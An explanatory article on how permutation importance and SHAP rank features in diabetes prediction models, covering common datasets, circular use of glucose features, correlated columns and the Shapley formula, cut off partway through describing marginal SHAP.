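# Feature-importance explanations of diabetes prediction models and whether clinicians can trust them

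## What diabetes prediction models do and what data they learn from

A diabetes prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure or body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), to estimate how likely that person is to have or develop diabetes. These facts are the model's features. Many recent models use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the formula to thousands of past records. The fitted formula is usually too long for anyone to read, so researchers tend to publish the model with a feature-importance explanation, which ranks the features said to drive its predictions.

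Two methods produce most of these rankings. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between one patient's score and the average score among the features. Both are post-hoc methods, which means they are separate from the model and applied after it is trained. Authors address the rankings to clinicians, who may want to know why a program flagged a patient, and often present the top features as the factors that matter in diabetes itself. How far a clinician can trust such a list depends partly on what the model predicts and whose records it learned from.

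### Type 2 diabetes and the tests that define it

Most of the models concern type 2 diabetes, the most common form. In type 2 diabetes, glucose builds up in the blood because the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose into the cells, or stops responding to it properly. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 830 million people have diabetes of any type. The International Diabetes Federation's *What is diabetes* page gives a lower figure of 589 million adults and forecasts 853 million by 2050.

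Doctors diagnose the disease from blood. A fasting glucose test measures the sugar in the blood after at least eight hours without food. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it, and it reflects the average glucose level over the past two to three months. In a glucose tolerance test the patient drinks a fixed dose of glucose and a laboratory measures the blood two hours later. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) has these cut-offs:

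| Test | Prediabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 5.7–6.4% | 6.5% or more |
| Fasting glucose | 100–125 mg/dL | 126 mg/dL or more |
| Glucose two hours after the drink | 140–199 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL or more |

Unless the patient has clear symptoms, a diagnosis requires two abnormal results, either from two different tests or from one test done twice. The tests identify overlapping but different groups of people, and the two-hour glucose test finds more cases than the fasting glucose or HbA1c test. Risk rises gradually, with no jump at cut-offs such as 126 mg/dL for fasting glucose. A dataset that labels people "diabetes" or "no diabetes" from one reading therefore includes some labels that a clinic would consider provisional.

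### Detecting, forecasting and following the disease

Papers use the word "prediction" for three different tasks. One is detection, which means finding people who have diabetes now and may not know it. Türkoğlu Genç and Yildiz (2026), in *The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) Combined with Explainable Machine Learning*, did this with the records of 2,033 adults with no earlier diagnosis at a family health centre in Turkey. Blood tests from the same visit put 935 of them (46%) in the prediabetes or diabetes range. Detection is useful because about 45% of adults with diabetes don't know they have it, according to the federation's figures cited in the paper.

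Forecasting models estimate which people without diabetes will develop it within a set time. In *Chronic Disease Prediction Using the Common Data Model*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2022) aimed to forecast diagnoses over ten years from a South Korean hospital's records.

Other models predict complications or response to treatment in people who already have diabetes. *Prediction of Six-Month Glycemic Status in Type 2 Diabetes* used the records of 806 outpatients to predict whether HbA1c would be below 7% six months later. A patient's starting HbA1c alone predicted this practically as well as it did with all the other features added.

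Predicting future disease is easily confused with detecting existing disease. *Machine learning and SHAP value interpretation for predicting cardiovascular disease risk* covers people with diabetes and uses a US survey that examines each participant once. The title refers to predicting risk, but without follow-up, a model fitted to these data can only identify people who already have heart disease. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a review, separates the two tasks more carefully. It found 26 studies with 110 models, treated the three longitudinal studies as supplementary, and based its conclusions about clinical performance on the studies that identify present cases.

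The distinction between detection and forecasting matters when reading a feature ranking. In a detection study, a feature may be a consequence of the disease. For example, someone who has had diabetes for ten years may have difficulty walking because of it, and that difficulty then helps a model identify them. This is less likely in a forecast, which uses features recorded before the diagnosis, though undiagnosed disease can still affect those features.

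### Points scores, boosted trees and the AUC

The simplest models need no computer. The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC), which Lindström and Tuomilehto developed in 2003, uses eight pieces of information: age, BMI, waist circumference, physical activity, diet, use of blood-pressure medication, any past finding of high blood glucose, and family history of diabetes. Each answer earns points, so anyone can see which answers produced the total. Totals range from 0 to 26, and a higher total means a higher risk of type 2 diabetes in the next ten years.

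Boosted trees are the usual machine-learning alternative. A decision tree sorts patients by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether BMI is above 30 and, if so, whether age is above 55. Each chain ends in a number that raises or lowers the risk score. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after adding the earlier trees together. The final score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for building these models. Boosted trees can capture curved relations and combinations of features without the analyst having to specify them, but they lack the transparency of the points score.

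Models are usually compared by their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with diabetes a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. For example, if two people with diabetes score 0.7 and 0.3, and three people without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly, all but 0.3 and 0.5, so its AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score doesn't change it, and a model with a good AUC can still greatly overestimate or underestimate risk.

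More complex models often predict little better than simple ones. Türkoğlu Genç and Yildiz tested the FINDRISC total on 407 people held out from training, and it reached an AUC of 0.833. A CatBoost model that used the total and 15 routine clinical and laboratory features reached 0.840. Its gain over a CatBoost model that used only the total was 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.022). FINDRISC probably performed better here than it would in most clinics, because nearly half the sample had raised glucose and one of the eight items is about past high readings. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found AUCs between 0.694 and 0.755 for FINDRISC.

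### The data

The Pima Indians Diabetes Database is the dataset most often used to train diabetes prediction models. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) repeats one count that 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained on it. According to the database's documentation (National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, 1990), it covers 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona, of whom 268 tested positive for diabetes. It has eight features: number of pregnancies, two-hour glucose, diastolic blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, BMI, a family-history score and age.

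The Pima dataset has serious faults. Its documentation lists no missing values, but many women have a recorded insulin level, skin-fold thickness or blood pressure of zero, which no living person can have. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, treat the zeros as missing values and find that insulin is missing for 48.70% of the women and skin-fold thickness for 29.56%. The documented average insulin level of 79.8 includes those zeros; without them, it is about 156. A model trained on the raw file treats about half the women as having no insulin, when their levels were simply not recorded. The population is also unusual. *Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians* (1978) reported new cases at 19 times the rate in Rochester, Minnesota, so a feature ranking from these women may not hold elsewhere. Sirocchi and colleagues add that the collection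 of the data has raised ethical concerns.

The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a yearly telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is at the other extreme of size. The file that modellers use has 253,680 records and 21 features from 2015. All the data are self-reported, with no blood tests. Respondents say whether a doctor has ever told them that they had diabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as healthy. Age comes in 13 bands, and the label usually combines prediabetes with diabetes. About 13.9% of the records are positive, while the CDC estimates that 10.0–10.5% of adults have diagnosed diabetes. Including prediabetes probably explains part of the difference. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute another part to the over-representation of older people. They note that modellers, themselves included, leave out the survey weights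 that would correct for it.

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) covers far fewer people, around 5,000 a year, but it includes physical examinations and blood tests as well as questions. Researchers can therefore use laboratory results to label who has diabetes, including people who do not know they have it. Each person appears only once, so the data suit models that detect existing diabetes but do not directly show who develops it later.

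Health records follow people over time, but they cover only people who seek care and include only the tests that someone ordered. Lee and colleagues began with 790,822 hospital patients. They excluded people with earlier chronic disease or missing essential data and balanced the groups, which left 2,848 people, half of whom were later diagnosed with diabetes. Those later diagnosed were on average 54.9 years old and the comparison group 40.2, so age is almost certain to rank high in any list of important features.

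Prospective cohorts, which enrol people and then follow them for decades, are the best source for forecasting. The Nurses' Health Study enrolled 121,700 women in 1976 and the Health Professionals Follow-up Study enrolled 51,529 men in 1986, with new questionnaires every two years. Even in these cohorts, the way participants are selected for analysis affects which features rank as important. Gul, Ayturan and Hardalaç (2024), in *PyCaret for Predicting Type 2 Diabetes*, used 5,672 participants from a subset of cases and healthy controls chosen by an earlier genetic project. Cases and controls were of similar age, so age could not distinguish them, and family history ranked near the top. Age matters for diabetes in both the Korean and the American data, but whether a model could use it depended on how researchers selected the patients.

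### Circular prediction

If researchers label as diabetic everyone whose HbA1c is 6.5% or more, and also give the model HbA1c as a feature, the model can classify every patient correctly by checking whether HbA1c is at least 6.5%. The AUC is then 1 and no other feature can improve it, so an importance method that describes the model correctly must rank HbA1c first and put everything else at or near zero. The ranking would be the same whether excess weight caused every case of diabetes or none, because it only reflects how the disease was defined. A doctor therefore learns nothing about causes from reading that "HbA1c is the most important predictor".

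Real datasets are messier because labels may come from an old diagnosis, a second test, or patients whose treatment has lowered their glucose, but glucose still strongly influences predictions. The GLM7 index is a formula that multiplies fasting glucose by age, BMI, insulin and blood fats. A published *Comment on* the index objects that its AUC of 0.98 for diabetes owes much to the glucose term. Türkoğlu Genç and Yildiz left fasting glucose and HbA1c out of their own model for this reason. They point to an XGBoost model that kept fasting glucose and reached an AUC of 0.993, with glucose accounting for 41% of the total importance.

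| Model | What it predicts | Glucose or HbA1c among the features? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM7 index | Diabetes | Yes, fasting glucose | 0.98 |
| Lee and colleagues | Diagnosis within ten years | Yes, fasting glucose | 0.93 |
| Türkoğlu Genç and Yildiz | Raised glucose now | No, though FINDRISC asks about past high readings | 0.84 |
| Aich and colleagues, on BRFSS | Diabetes or prediabetes now | No | 0.82 |
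| Gul and colleagues | Type 2 diabetes | No | 0.77–0.79 |

The BRFSS figure comes from *A copula based supervised filter for feature selection* (Aich, Murshed and colleagues, 2026), which used 10 of the 21 features. These models differ in population and outcome as well as in their features, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the glucose tests. Neither can the AUCs that Kishore and Navaneethan obtained on two separate datasets, 0.978 with biomarkers and 0.782 without. *A data-driven approach to predicting diabetes and cardiovascular disease with machine learning* made a fairer comparison by fitting models to the same dataset, NHANES, with and without laboratory results. The laboratory results raised accuracy by 13% for one definition of the outcome and 14% for the other. The paper concluded that models with laboratory data "do not present a realistic model". Survey answers and body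 measurements are what a screening programme would have before drawing blood.

Forecasting avoids the problem only if the people are free of diabetes at the start. In the Korean study, the future cases already had an average fasting glucose of 136.7 mg/dL, above the diagnostic cut-off of 126, while the comparison group averaged 96.0. Some of these patients evidently met the glucose criterion before they were diagnosed, and for those patients the model detected existing disease. As expected, fasting glucose ranked first by average SHAP value at 1.895, ahead of age at 1.271 and BMI at 0.245. The Pima dataset has a looser version of the same overlap, because two-hour glucose is a feature and a two-hour glucose of at least 200 mg/dL at any survey examination defines the outcome.

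### A typical published ranking

BRFSS contains no glucose tests, so a ranking made from it avoids the most obvious circularity. Donmez, Kutlu and Freeman (2024), in *Machine Learning Interpretability in Diabetes Risk Assessment*, ran a common type of analysis. They trained XGBoost on 70% of the 253,680 records, using 100 trees at most six levels deep, and tested it on the remaining 76,104. Then they averaged the absolute SHAP values for each feature. Respondents' own rating of their general health, from excellent to poor, ranked first at 0.674, followed by high blood pressure at 0.523, age at 0.413 and BMI at 0.401.

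The model classified 86.6% of the test records correctly. Predicting no diabetes or prediabetes for everyone would have been right 86.2% of the time, because 65,605 of the 76,104 records had neither. At its standard threshold, the model found 1,786 of the 10,499 positive cases, or 17.0%. The paper doesn't include an AUC, but Aich and colleagues got 0.823 on the same survey, which suggests that XGBoost can rank these patients by risk reasonably well even when its yes-or-no predictions miss most of the cases.

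Based on the ranking, the authors call the four top features "key markers of diabetes risk" and write that the findings allow "more focused interventions" on the important variables. They concede that they did no thorough statistical analysis of the SHAP values.

### Four questions in the word "important"

"General health is the most important feature" can mean any of four things, and evidence that it is true in one sense may be no evidence that it is true in another.

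One could test whether the model's accuracy depends on the general-health feature by shuffling those answers among the respondents and counting the extra mistakes. Donmez and colleagues did not do this, but they did find that accuracy stayed at 86.6% after they dropped six of the 21 features, including smoking and fruit consumption.

A feature's average importance over a quarter of a million people is a poor guide to how much it moved one patient's score. BMI ranks fourth overall, but for one respondent with a BMI of 47, whom the model correctly flagged, its SHAP value was 0.952, compared with 0.582 for high blood pressure.

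The authors got almost the same four averages from the model with 15 features and took this as a sign of resilience. But both runs used the same records, algorithm and explanation method, so they don't show whether the averages would change with a new sample, another training run or another explanation method.

Before recommending an intervention, a doctor needs to know whether changing the feature would change the patient's risk, which is a question about causal effect. Losing weight may well lower both the model's score and the real risk. Rating one's health as "good" instead of "poor" in a telephone interview also lowers the score, but it doesn't change blood glucose. More focused interventions depend on telling these two cases apart, which SHAP values computed from one telephone interview per person cannot do.

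## How permutation importance measures a model's dependence on a feature

If a diabetes model depends on BMI, giving every patient someone else's BMI should make its predictions worse. If the model ignores BMI, its predictions won't change at all. Permutation importance turns this idea into a number in six steps:

1. Fit the model, and make no further changes to it.
2. Measure its accuracy, for example its AUC, on patients held out from the fitting.
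3. Shuffle one column, such as BMI, among those patients, leaving the other features and the diagnoses in place.
4. Measure the accuracy again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles and average the results.
6. Put the column back and go on to the next feature.

With the AUC as the measure and K shuffles, the formula is:

importance = AUC on the original data − (AUC after shuffle 1 + … + AUC after shuffle K) / K

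Shuffling the BMI column preserves its average and spread but removes its information about who has diabetes. Deleting the column wouldn't work, because the fitted model still requires a BMI for each patient.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of one part that depends on age and another that depends on BMI. Here are five patients, with their scores before and after two random shuffles of the BMI part:

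| Patient | Diabetes | Age part | BMI part | Score | After shuffle 1 | After shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| C | No | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| D | No | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| E | No | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| AUC | | | | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The first shuffle lowers the AUC by 0.50. The second gives patient B a high BMI and raises the AUC by 0.17. The average loss over the two shuffles, 0.17, is the importance of BMI. It measures how much the model depends on BMI across the five patients as a group. It can't explain why patient A's score is high. SHAP values are used to explain individual scores.

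An importance score from five patients and two shuffles depends far too much on chance. More shuffles average out the randomness of the shuffling, but not the randomness in which patients were chosen. *FORTE* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compared using more shuffles with using more rows for 381 groups of features. One shuffle of 150,000 rows agreed better with a ranking from 1.5 million rows than ten shuffles of 15,000 rows did, by 0.11 to 0.28 in rank correlation, with the same amount of computation. A test set made from a fifth of the Pima data has only about 150 women, and more shuffles can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few patients.

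### From random forests to model reliance

Breiman (2001) introduced the method in *Random Forests* for a model in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree is trained on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the patients. Breiman shuffled a feature's values among each tree's held-out patients, collected the trees' votes on those patients and reported the percentage rise in the forest's error rate.

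Breiman's examples include a 768-person diabetes dataset. Breiman gives only column numbers, but in the standard order of the Pima file, column 2 is glucose, column 6 is BMI and column 8 is age. Shuffling each feature ranked glucose far ahead, followed by age and then BMI. Breiman then fitted new forests with fewer features. The error rate was 29.7% with glucose alone and 23.1% with all eight features. Adding age to glucose lowered the error rate only to 29.4%, while adding BMI lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explains that age added less than BMI, despite ranking higher, because it carries some of the same information as glucose. If two columns are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by about the same amount. Adding the second column to a forest that already has the first doesn't improve its predictions.

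The modern definition applies to any model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call it model reliance:

model reliance = expected error with the feature's values switched between patients / expected error with the original values

A ratio of 2 means that permuting the feature doubles the model's error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature. Fisher and colleagues note that the difference between the two errors could be used instead of the ratio. Both measures rank the features of a single model in the same order, but they can disagree when comparing models. For example, a rise in error from 0.10 to 0.20 and a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 are equal as differences, but the ratios are 2 and 1.33.

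Instead of shuffling a feature's values at random, one estimate gives each patient the value of every other patient in turn. For 768 people, that takes 589,056 predictions per feature. A version that needs fewer predictions splits the sample in half and swaps values between the halves. Both versions measure how much one fitted model relies on the feature, and another model that predicts almost as well may rely on it much more or much less.

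### Accuracy measure, prevalence and test data

A permutation score is in the units of the accuracy measure the analyst chose. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) gives a heart-attack prediction example that measures scores as losses of recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. The feature for angina and heart attack scored 0.15, age 0.105 and smoking status 0.015. These scores are not comparable with scores measured as losses of AUC.

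The choice of metric can make the same damage to a model look trivial or severe. The BRFSS model that Donmez and colleagues trained was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone. If shuffling a feature made this model predict "no" every time, its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, but its recall would fall from 17% to zero.

How much accuracy falls also depends on how common diabetes is in the sample. Suppose the model finds 80% of the people with diabetes before a feature is shuffled and 50% afterwards, and does just as well as before on everyone else. Its accuracy then falls by 13.8 percentage points in a sample where 46% of people have diabetes, as in the Turkish health centre, but by 3 points where 10% do.

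The AUC is steadier across prevalences. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) ranked six models on 156 datasets with different prevalences, and the AUC rankings varied less than those from any other metric tested, including predictive values (the share of positive or negative results that are correct). That experiment ranked models, but Janitza and colleagues had already used the AUC to measure the importance of features in 2013. Their version for random forests, described in *Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem* (2023), defines importance as the average loss of AUC over the trees. Prevalence still affects this measure somewhat because the replacement values come from the sample itself. A healthy person is more likely to receive a diabetic glucose level when half the sample has diabetes than when few people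 do.

Permutation importance also depends on whether the analyst shuffles the feature in the training data or in held-out data. A flexible model given a column of random numbers can partly memorise which number went with which patient. Shuffling that column will then raise the error on the training patients, but its importance on new patients will be close to zero. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can give sound estimates if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the models being considered. Held-out data is safer for boosted trees, which can fit their training records very closely.

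### Two columns for the same glucose

Strongly correlated features cause problems for permutation importance under every accuracy measure. The arithmetic is easiest in a linear model that predicts a number, such as next year's HbA1c, from features standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. If glucose has coefficient b, shuffling replaces a patient's glucose x with another patient's glucose x′ and shifts the prediction by b(x′ − x). The average of (x′ − x)² is 2 for two unrelated draws from a column with variance 1. Because the shift is unrelated to the model's existing error, the mean squared error rises by 2b².

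In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) show that a feature's permutation importance in linear regression is 2b² times its variance, where b is the feature's coefficient. They report the square root of this quantity. Correlation with other features affects the result only through the fitted coefficient.

With b = 1, glucose scores 2. If we add a second, nearly identical glucose column and the model splits the weight evenly, with b = 0.5 for each, the predictions barely change because the two weights still add up to 1. But each column now scores only 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If BMI has a coefficient of 0.6, it scores 0.72 and moves from second place to first.

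The even split is only one of many ways to divide the weight. If the two columns are identical, all of these models give every patient the same prediction:

| Weight on glucose column 1 | Weight on glucose column 2 | Score of column 1 | Score of column 2 | Score of BMI | Both glucose columns shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2 |
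| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2 |

Each score is correct for its own formula, but the second row isn't evidence that BMI matters more than glucose. Many fitting programs favour that row because they penalise large squared coefficients, and 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1².

In tree models, correlation between features can instead inflate their importance scores. Bladen and colleagues consider an outcome that depends on four features, each with a coefficient of 2, two of which are strongly correlated. A tree splits on one feature at a time. At the first splits, either of the correlated features appears to have a coefficient of about 4 because it also captures the other's effect. The tree therefore tends to choose these two features for its early splits, which inflates their scores.

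### Patients who could not exist

HbA1c and fasting glucose rise together. Shuffling HbA1c gives some patients an HbA1c of 11% with a normal fasting glucose of 90 mg/dL, a combination almost nobody has. In the Pima data, shuffling the pregnancy column could give a 21-year-old ten pregnancies. The model still scores such patients, but it was trained on nobody like them, so part of the measured loss comes from more or less arbitrary predictions.

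*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) mainly objects that shuffling a feature tests the model on unrealistic combinations of values. For example, if a model's features include both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. A 2021 journal version added Zhou as a third author.

To measure the effect, they generated data from a formula they had chosen, so they knew the correct ranking of the features. The ten features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the last four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version all ten features were independent, and in the other the first two had a correlation of 0.9. For each version, they drew fifty datasets of 2,000 records and fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression.

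When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three models. When the first two features were correlated, the ranking stayed correct for the linear regression. For the forest and the neural network, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In a further test, the correlated features each had a coefficient of 0.8 and should have ranked below those three. When the correlation was strong, larger samples of up to 5,000 records reduced the ranking error but did not eliminate it.

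A smaller experiment with a random forest shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. No records combined a low feature 1 with a high feature 2 until shuffling created them. For such a record, a tree averages the outcomes of training records in which both features are low or both are high, depending on which feature its splits used. The forest's predictions for these records changed with feature 2, so shuffling feature 2 raised the error.

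How much shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the simulation and compared the scores with exact values. Shuffling inflated the scores of the two correlated features in the random forest, but scores in the neural network and linear regression stayed close to their values for independent features. The forest also fitted the data less well, explaining 85% of the variance against 99% for the other two. Boosted trees, like forests, split on one feature at a time, so the forest's result is probably the better guide to most diabetes models.

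Permutation importance can also mislead when the model is linear. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with products of pairs of features to 506 records of house prices. Shuffling one feature raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been more accurate than using the model on the shuffled data. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72.

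*TRIP* (2025) presents a statistical test for whether shuffling has made a model predict on inputs outside its data. In its simulations, correlated features had much higher importance scores under plain shuffling than under restricted shuffling, and the test flagged them. Independent features had about the same scores under both methods.

### Conditional shuffling, refitting and shuffling in groups

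Conditional shuffling gives each patient a new value that fits the patient's other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a practical method in which the analyst fits a second model to predict one feature, such as fasting glucose, from all the others, and then shuffles only what that model leaves unexplained. For example, the second model might predict 250 mg/dL for a patient with an HbA1c of 11% whose real value is 262, leaving a remainder of +12. If the shuffle replaces this with another patient's remainder of −8, the new glucose is 242, which is plausible for someone with that HbA1c.

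This works properly only if the remainders are unrelated to the other features. If glucose varies far more among people with a high HbA1c than among healthy people, for example, a healthy patient can receive a remainder that is much too large. Borgonovo and colleagues found that some of the new points still fell outside the data. To fix this, they convert each feature's ranks to a bell curve before shuffling and convert them back afterwards.

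The conditional score measures only the information a feature adds to the others. Suppose the linear model puts all its weight, b = 1, on one of two glucose columns that have a correlation of 0.95. Once the second column is known, the first has a remaining variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Its score drops from 2 to about 0.2, although the model gets all its information about glucose from that column. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises conditional shuffling because it can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated features.

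Refitting avoids artificial patients. The analyst removes the feature, trains a new model and compares the two models' accuracy. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, because it compares two models and doesn't show how much either relies on the feature. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models, refitting and conditional shuffling give approximately the same importance, apart from a factor of two. They also tried shuffling a feature and then retraining, using a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other columns contained much of the same information.

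Group shuffling moves correlated columns together, so each patient receives another patient's glucose and HbA1c as a pair. This gives the score of 2 in the last column of the glucose table, no matter how the model divides the weight between the two features. The pair remains realistic, but it may not fit the patient's age or BMI. Hooker and Mentch write that the most reliable check they know of for hidden importance is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then refit the model.

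The four methods differ in their results for two nearly identical glucose columns with a weight of 0.5 each:

| Method | What a high score means | Score for the two columns | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling | This model's accuracy depends on the column | 0.5 each | None |
| Conditional shuffling | The model uses information that only this column has | Near 0 each | A second model for each feature |
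| Refitting | Other columns cannot replace this one | Near 0 each | A new training run for each feature |
| Group shuffling | This model's accuracy depends on the group | About 2 for the pair | Deciding which features belong together |

A clinic that wants to know whether it can stop measuring HbA1c needs to refit the model without it. Group shuffling is better for measuring how much a model depends on blood glucose in general. Plain shuffling can show how much a faulty HbA1c column would harm the model's predictions, provided the faulty values resemble shuffled ones.

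### Impurity importance

Features in tree models can also be ranked without shuffling. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that impurity importance is more common for these models because it comes directly from building the trees. A group of patients is impure if it mixes people with and without diabetes. The usual measure, Gini impurity, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with diabetes. Suppose a question about BMI divides 100 patients, half of them with diabetes, into two groups of 50 with shares of 80% and 20%. The impurity falls from 0.50 to 0.32, and the difference of 0.18 counts toward BMI's importance. BMI's importance is the total of these reductions over all the trees, with larger groups counting for more. Boosting programs have a similar measure called gain, which adds up the reductions in training error.

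Impurity importance favours features with many distinct values. In BRFSS, high blood pressure is a yes-or-no answer and allows one split. Age has 13 bands and allows 12, while BMI allows dozens. Even if none of the three were related to diabetes, the best of the BMI splits would usually separate the training patients slightly better by luck than the single blood pressure split. Loh and Zhou (2021), in *Variable Importance Scores*, compared eleven existing importance methods with one of their own. On data without missing values, eight methods gave scores that were too high or too low depending on the type of variable and whether it was related to other variables. Lucky splits add little to permutation importance measured on held-out patients, because they don't improve predictions for new patients.

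## How SHAP divides one patient's predicted risk among the features

SHAP explains a single patient's score, which permutation importance can't do. It divides the difference between that score and the average score among the features, using a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players.

### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule needs a payoff for every possible group of players. Suppose a diabetes model has three features, and these invented numbers are the risks it would predict for one patient from each subset of them:

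| Known features | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Glucose | 28% |
| BMI | 16% |
| Age | 13% |
| Glucose and BMI | 40% |
| Glucose and age | 34% |
| BMI and age | 22% |
| All three | 52% |

SHAP divides 42 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 52%, among the features. Glucose adds 18 points if it is added first, 24 if it is added after BMI, 21 after age, and 30 after both. Shapley's rule averages a feature's contribution over all six orders in which the three features can be added. Glucose is first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after BMI and once after age. Its Shapley value is (18 + 18 + 24 + 21 + 30 + 30) / 6 = 23.5 points. BMI gets 11.5 and age gets 7, so the three values add up to 42.

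For M players, the formula for player i is:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the payoff of group S, |S| is the number of its members, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. The second bracket is the payoff that player i then adds.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list the four properties that single out this formula:

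- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the whole payoff, less the payoff of the empty group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's values are added too.

No other rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which breaks the game into pieces. In the example, glucose alone is worth 18 points, BMI alone 6 and age alone 3. Another 6 points appear only when glucose and BMI are both known, 3 only with glucose and age, 3 only with BMI and age, and the last 3 only with all three. Age is a null player in the glucose–BMI piece, so it gets none of those 6 points, and symmetry and efficiency require that glucose and BMI get 3 each. By linearity, glucose's total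 is 18 + 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 23.5 points. The rule therefore splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained individual classifications this way. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods describe a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. They proved that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline plus all the SHAP values equals the patient's score. Missingness means that a feature marked as missing gets a SHAP value of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, the feature's SHAP value can't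 fall.

Some popular methods fail the consistency test. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small tree models of disease risk. The first predicts a risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average is 20, so SHAP has 60 points to divide for someone with both symptoms and gives 30 to each. The second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and cough's SHAP value rises to 35 while fever's stays at 30. An older method credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split in the tree. The second tree splits on cough first, so this method cuts cough's credit from 40 to 25 even though cough now matters more. Gain, the built-in measure in boosting programs, has the same fault.

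Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 online workers to divide the 60 points in the first model, and the equal split was the most common answer. But fever and cough have identical roles in that model, so the survey is little evidence of whether people would agree with SHAP in harder cases.

### What the model predicts when a feature is unknown

The Shapley proofs assume that the payoff for every subset of features is known. But a fitted model needs a value in every column, so it cannot make a prediction from "glucose 150, BMI and age unknown". Two analysts who fill in the missing values differently can get different SHAP values from the same model and patient. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask every paper that presents Shapley values to state how it filled in missing values.

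Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, fills the gaps from background data, a set of reference patients:

1. Keep this patient's values for the known features.
2. Copy the values of the other features from one background patient.
3. Run the model on the mixture.
4. Repeat with every background patient and average the predictions.

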